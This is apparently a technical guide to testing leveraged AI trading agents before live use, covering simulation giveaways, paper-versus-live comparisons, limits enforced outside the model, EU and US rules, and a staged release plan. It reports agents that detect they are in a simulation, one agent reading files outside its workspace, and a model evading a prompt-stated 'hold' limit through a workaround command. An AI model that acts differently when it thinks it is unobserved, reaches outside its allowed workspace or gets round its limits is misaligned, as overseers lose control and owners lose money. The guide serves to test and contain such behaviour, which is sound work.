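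Some clues that an environment is simulated are easy to remove. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that looked after a crew in a simulator. The agents noticed equipment readings of zero at the start, timestamps that counted from zero, and placeholder names. One agent read files outside its workspace, found an attack labeled as test material, and refused it. After the researchers corrected these flaws, the agents stopped describing their environment as a simulation in their reports.

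A trading sandbox may have similar giveaways, such as an empty order history, a balance of exactly $10,000, orders that always execute at the displayed price, or a folder named "test".

To measure whether an agent acts differently when told the money is real, the tester can replay recorded situations and change only the line of the prompt that says whether the account holds simulated money or a customer's live money. The tester then compares the leverage and position sizes that the agent requests. The tester needs to run each version several times, because models' choices vary between identical runs.

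Testing 200 situations under two labels, three times each, takes 1,200 decisions. In a replay by Barton and colleagues, 416 situations cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. At those rates, the 1,200 decisions would cost about $24 or $590. If the agent requests more leverage under the live label, the sandbox result is too favorable. If it requests the same amount, that is weaker evidence that the result carries over, because the agent may not have believed the label.

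### The same agent with paper money and real money

Direct comparisons of paper and live trading are rare. Yu and colleagues tested four trading methods, and three earned less with real money than in paper trading. But real orders also executed at worse prices, so the gap doesn't show whether the agents made different decisions.

The DXAP platform has records of both paper and real-money accounts. The real-money accounts produced 5,035 executed orders from six users, with positions of $14 to $2,000. But Barton and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of account together and did not compare them.

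No published study appears to have compared how much the same leveraged agent borrows with paper money and with real money. Anyone who relies on a pass in paper trading is assuming that the agent would borrow no more with real money, and should state this assumption in the verdict.

### Limits that the agent cannot override

A limit enforced by ordinary software works the same way whether or not the agent treats the money as real. Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in the seven published trading systems with released code. They had a language model audit each release three times, ran a separate automated search, and settled disagreements by checking the code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss, position limit or drawdown limit outside the model.

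Some of the systems seem to have loss protection that does nothing. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model only fills it in as part of its report. FinAgent's code contains a strategy with a stop-loss that the program never uses. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither.

As published, none of these releases can send an order to a broker, so they can't lose money. But TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and a developer who connects it to a brokerage account gets no enforced limit unless they add one.

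Stating a limit in the prompt doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. In one of Nof1's trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to choose "hold" only three times in a row. Its reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then got around the rule by issuing a command to set a trading plan, and went back to holding.

Enforced limits change what the sandbox has to prove. Suppose that software keeps leverage at or below L and closes every position once the account has lost a fraction d of its starting balance. Before the last position closes, prices move against the agent by a further fraction g. Ignoring fees, the share of the starting balance that remains is at least:

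(1 − d) × (1 − L × g)

If d is 20%, the account keeps at least half its money as long as g stays below these values:

| Maximum leverage | Largest further price move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 5 | 7.5% |

The formula does not include the agent's judgment, so for this claim the tester does not need hundreds of simulated years to show that the agent rarely makes a ruinous decision. Instead, the tester has to show in the sandbox that the limits work when price data stop arriving, an order executes only in part, the software restarts with a position open, or the agent splits one large order into 20 small ones. The tester also has to estimate g from past and invented crashes. The formula does not cover transfers or an exchange that fails to pay.

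The limit must also stay in force. An owner who restarts the agent after every 20% loss has 51% of the money left after three stops and 41% after four.

Closing positions automatically suits one small account. If a company runs thousands of identical agents, automatic closing could make them all sell at once, which deepened the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation. The company could instead forbid borrowing and have the software freeze trading.

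### Adding the mechanism or shrinking the deployment

When a check fails, the tester can either add the missing mechanism to the sandbox and test again or restrict the live account to what the sandbox covered.

| Missing from the sandbox | Add it | Or restrict the live account |
|---|---|---|
| Margin calls and liquidation | Simulate the broker's or exchange's margin rules | Disable borrowing, short selling and options that could lead to borrowing |
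| Irreversible transfers | Keep the same wallet across runs and crashes | Require a person to approve each transfer |
| Default by an exchange | Write off part of the balance in some runs | Keep no more there than the owner can afford to lose |
| The agent's response to real money | Use the paper and live labels, though the agent may not believe them | Cap the capital and enforce limits in software |

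Restricting the account is usually faster and easier to verify. If the broker has disabled borrowing, the tester can submit an order larger than the available cash and confirm that the broker rejects it. The owner gives up whatever the agent would have earned by borrowing, but that may not be much, since the DXAP fleet and most models in Alpha Arena lost money.

Restrictions have weaknesses too. Someone may change the setting later, or approve transfers without reading them. A cap on capital limits the amount lost but doesn't make ruin less likely.

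Adding the mechanism to the sandbox makes more sense if the agent's purpose requires it, as with a hedge that needs short positions, or if customers will be able to borrow anyway. Adding it also shows how the agent responds to a margin call. But each new mechanism brings assumptions, such as DXAP's maintenance rate of 0.4%, and the developer has to update the mechanism whenever the exchange changes its rules. For a private owner, it seems better to restrict the account first and lift each restriction only after testing what it blocks.

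### What European and American rules require

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test each algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it works in stressed markets, and that it can be switched off if necessary. These tests must take place in an environment separate from live trading.

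The regulation also requires a controlled deployment, with limits set in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues. Every year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Canceling orders doesn't close existing positions, so an exchange could still liquidate a leveraged account afterward.

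In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or give customers access to one, to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The rule does not require brokers to test a customer's agent.

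Both sets of rules mainly protect markets and brokers. An agent could lose a customer's entire $10,000 through small, correctly priced orders without breaking either. The EU regulation does not normally cover a private customer who runs an agent, and the American rule concerns securities, so neither would usually apply to a private trader's perpetual futures.

Neither text mentions language models. According to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June 2026 about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents at registered brokers. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Neither the questions nor the warning includes guidance on how to test an agent. It is also unclear whether an unannounced change by a model's provider counts as a "substantial update" under the EU regulation.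 Firms should ask their regulator about newer guidance before relying on these older rules.

### A staged release for a $10,000 account

Suppose an owner wants an agent to trade bitcoin and ether perpetual futures with $10,000 and up to 2x leverage. The claim is that the account has less than a 1% chance of falling below $5,000 within a year, and the agent has passed the sandbox tests for it. Software outside the model enforces the leverage limit and closes all positions when the balance reaches the stop. The agent cannot transfer money.

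| Stage | Account | Length | Stop at | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper trading | $10,000 in pretend money, leverage up to 2 | 1 month | $8,000 | Whether data, tools and limits work at live prices | Real execution |
| Approved orders | $200, leverage up to 1; a person approves each order | 1 month | $160 | Real fees and prices | What the agent does unsupervised |
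| No borrowing | $1,000, leverage up to 1 | 2 months | $800 | Position sizes with real money | How the agent uses leverage |
| Small leveraged account | $1,000, leverage up to 2 | 3 months | $800 | Borrowing, funding payments and margin | Rare crashes |
| Full account | $10,000, leverage up to 2 | 1 year | $8,000 | Behavior at the intended size | A yearly chance of ruin below 1% |

The owner sets stop levels for the account balance before the release begins. If the balance reaches a stop level, or the agent places an order that nobody can explain, the agent goes back to the sandbox. The owner does not top up the account, even if the loss looks like bad luck.

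During the live stages, the tester runs the same orders through the sandbox every week and compares the balances. Suppose the sandbox assumes that orders execute at prices 0.03% worse than intended, but the live figure is 0.19%, as in Yu and colleagues' test. An agent that trades $2,000 a day with a $1,000 account then loses $3.20 a day more than the sandbox predicts, or almost 10% of the account in a month. The tester should put the live figure into the sandbox and repeat the ruin tests before allowing leverage.

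In the small leveraged account, the tester can also open a position by hand with $10 of isolated margin and let the exchange liquidate it. This test costs at most about $10 and shows whether the simulator predicts the right liquidation price and whether the agent detects that a position has disappeared.

The live stages mainly test whether the simulator is accurate. They can't establish that ruin is rare, because the three smaller stages last only six months combined, and six months without ruin would still be compatible at 95% confidence with a yearly chance of ruin above 99%. The evidence for the 1% limit therefore has to come from the sandbox runs and the enforced limits.

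In the full account, the software closes positions worth up to $16,000 when the balance falls to $8,000. If prices move another 10% against the agent before the orders execute, $6,400 remains. The agent has so far handled at most $1,000 of real money, so the tester should repeat the replay with the new balance in the prompt before adding the money.

After a later change, the agent goes back to the earliest stage that the change affects. A new model version or prompt has to be tested again in the sandbox and then in paper trading. If the owner wants to raise the leverage limit from 2 to 5, the agent has to pass the sandbox's ruin tests at 5 and then repeat the small leveraged stage. The stop would also have to be tighter, because at 5 times leverage a further 7.5% move against the position would take the account from $8,000 to $5,000.
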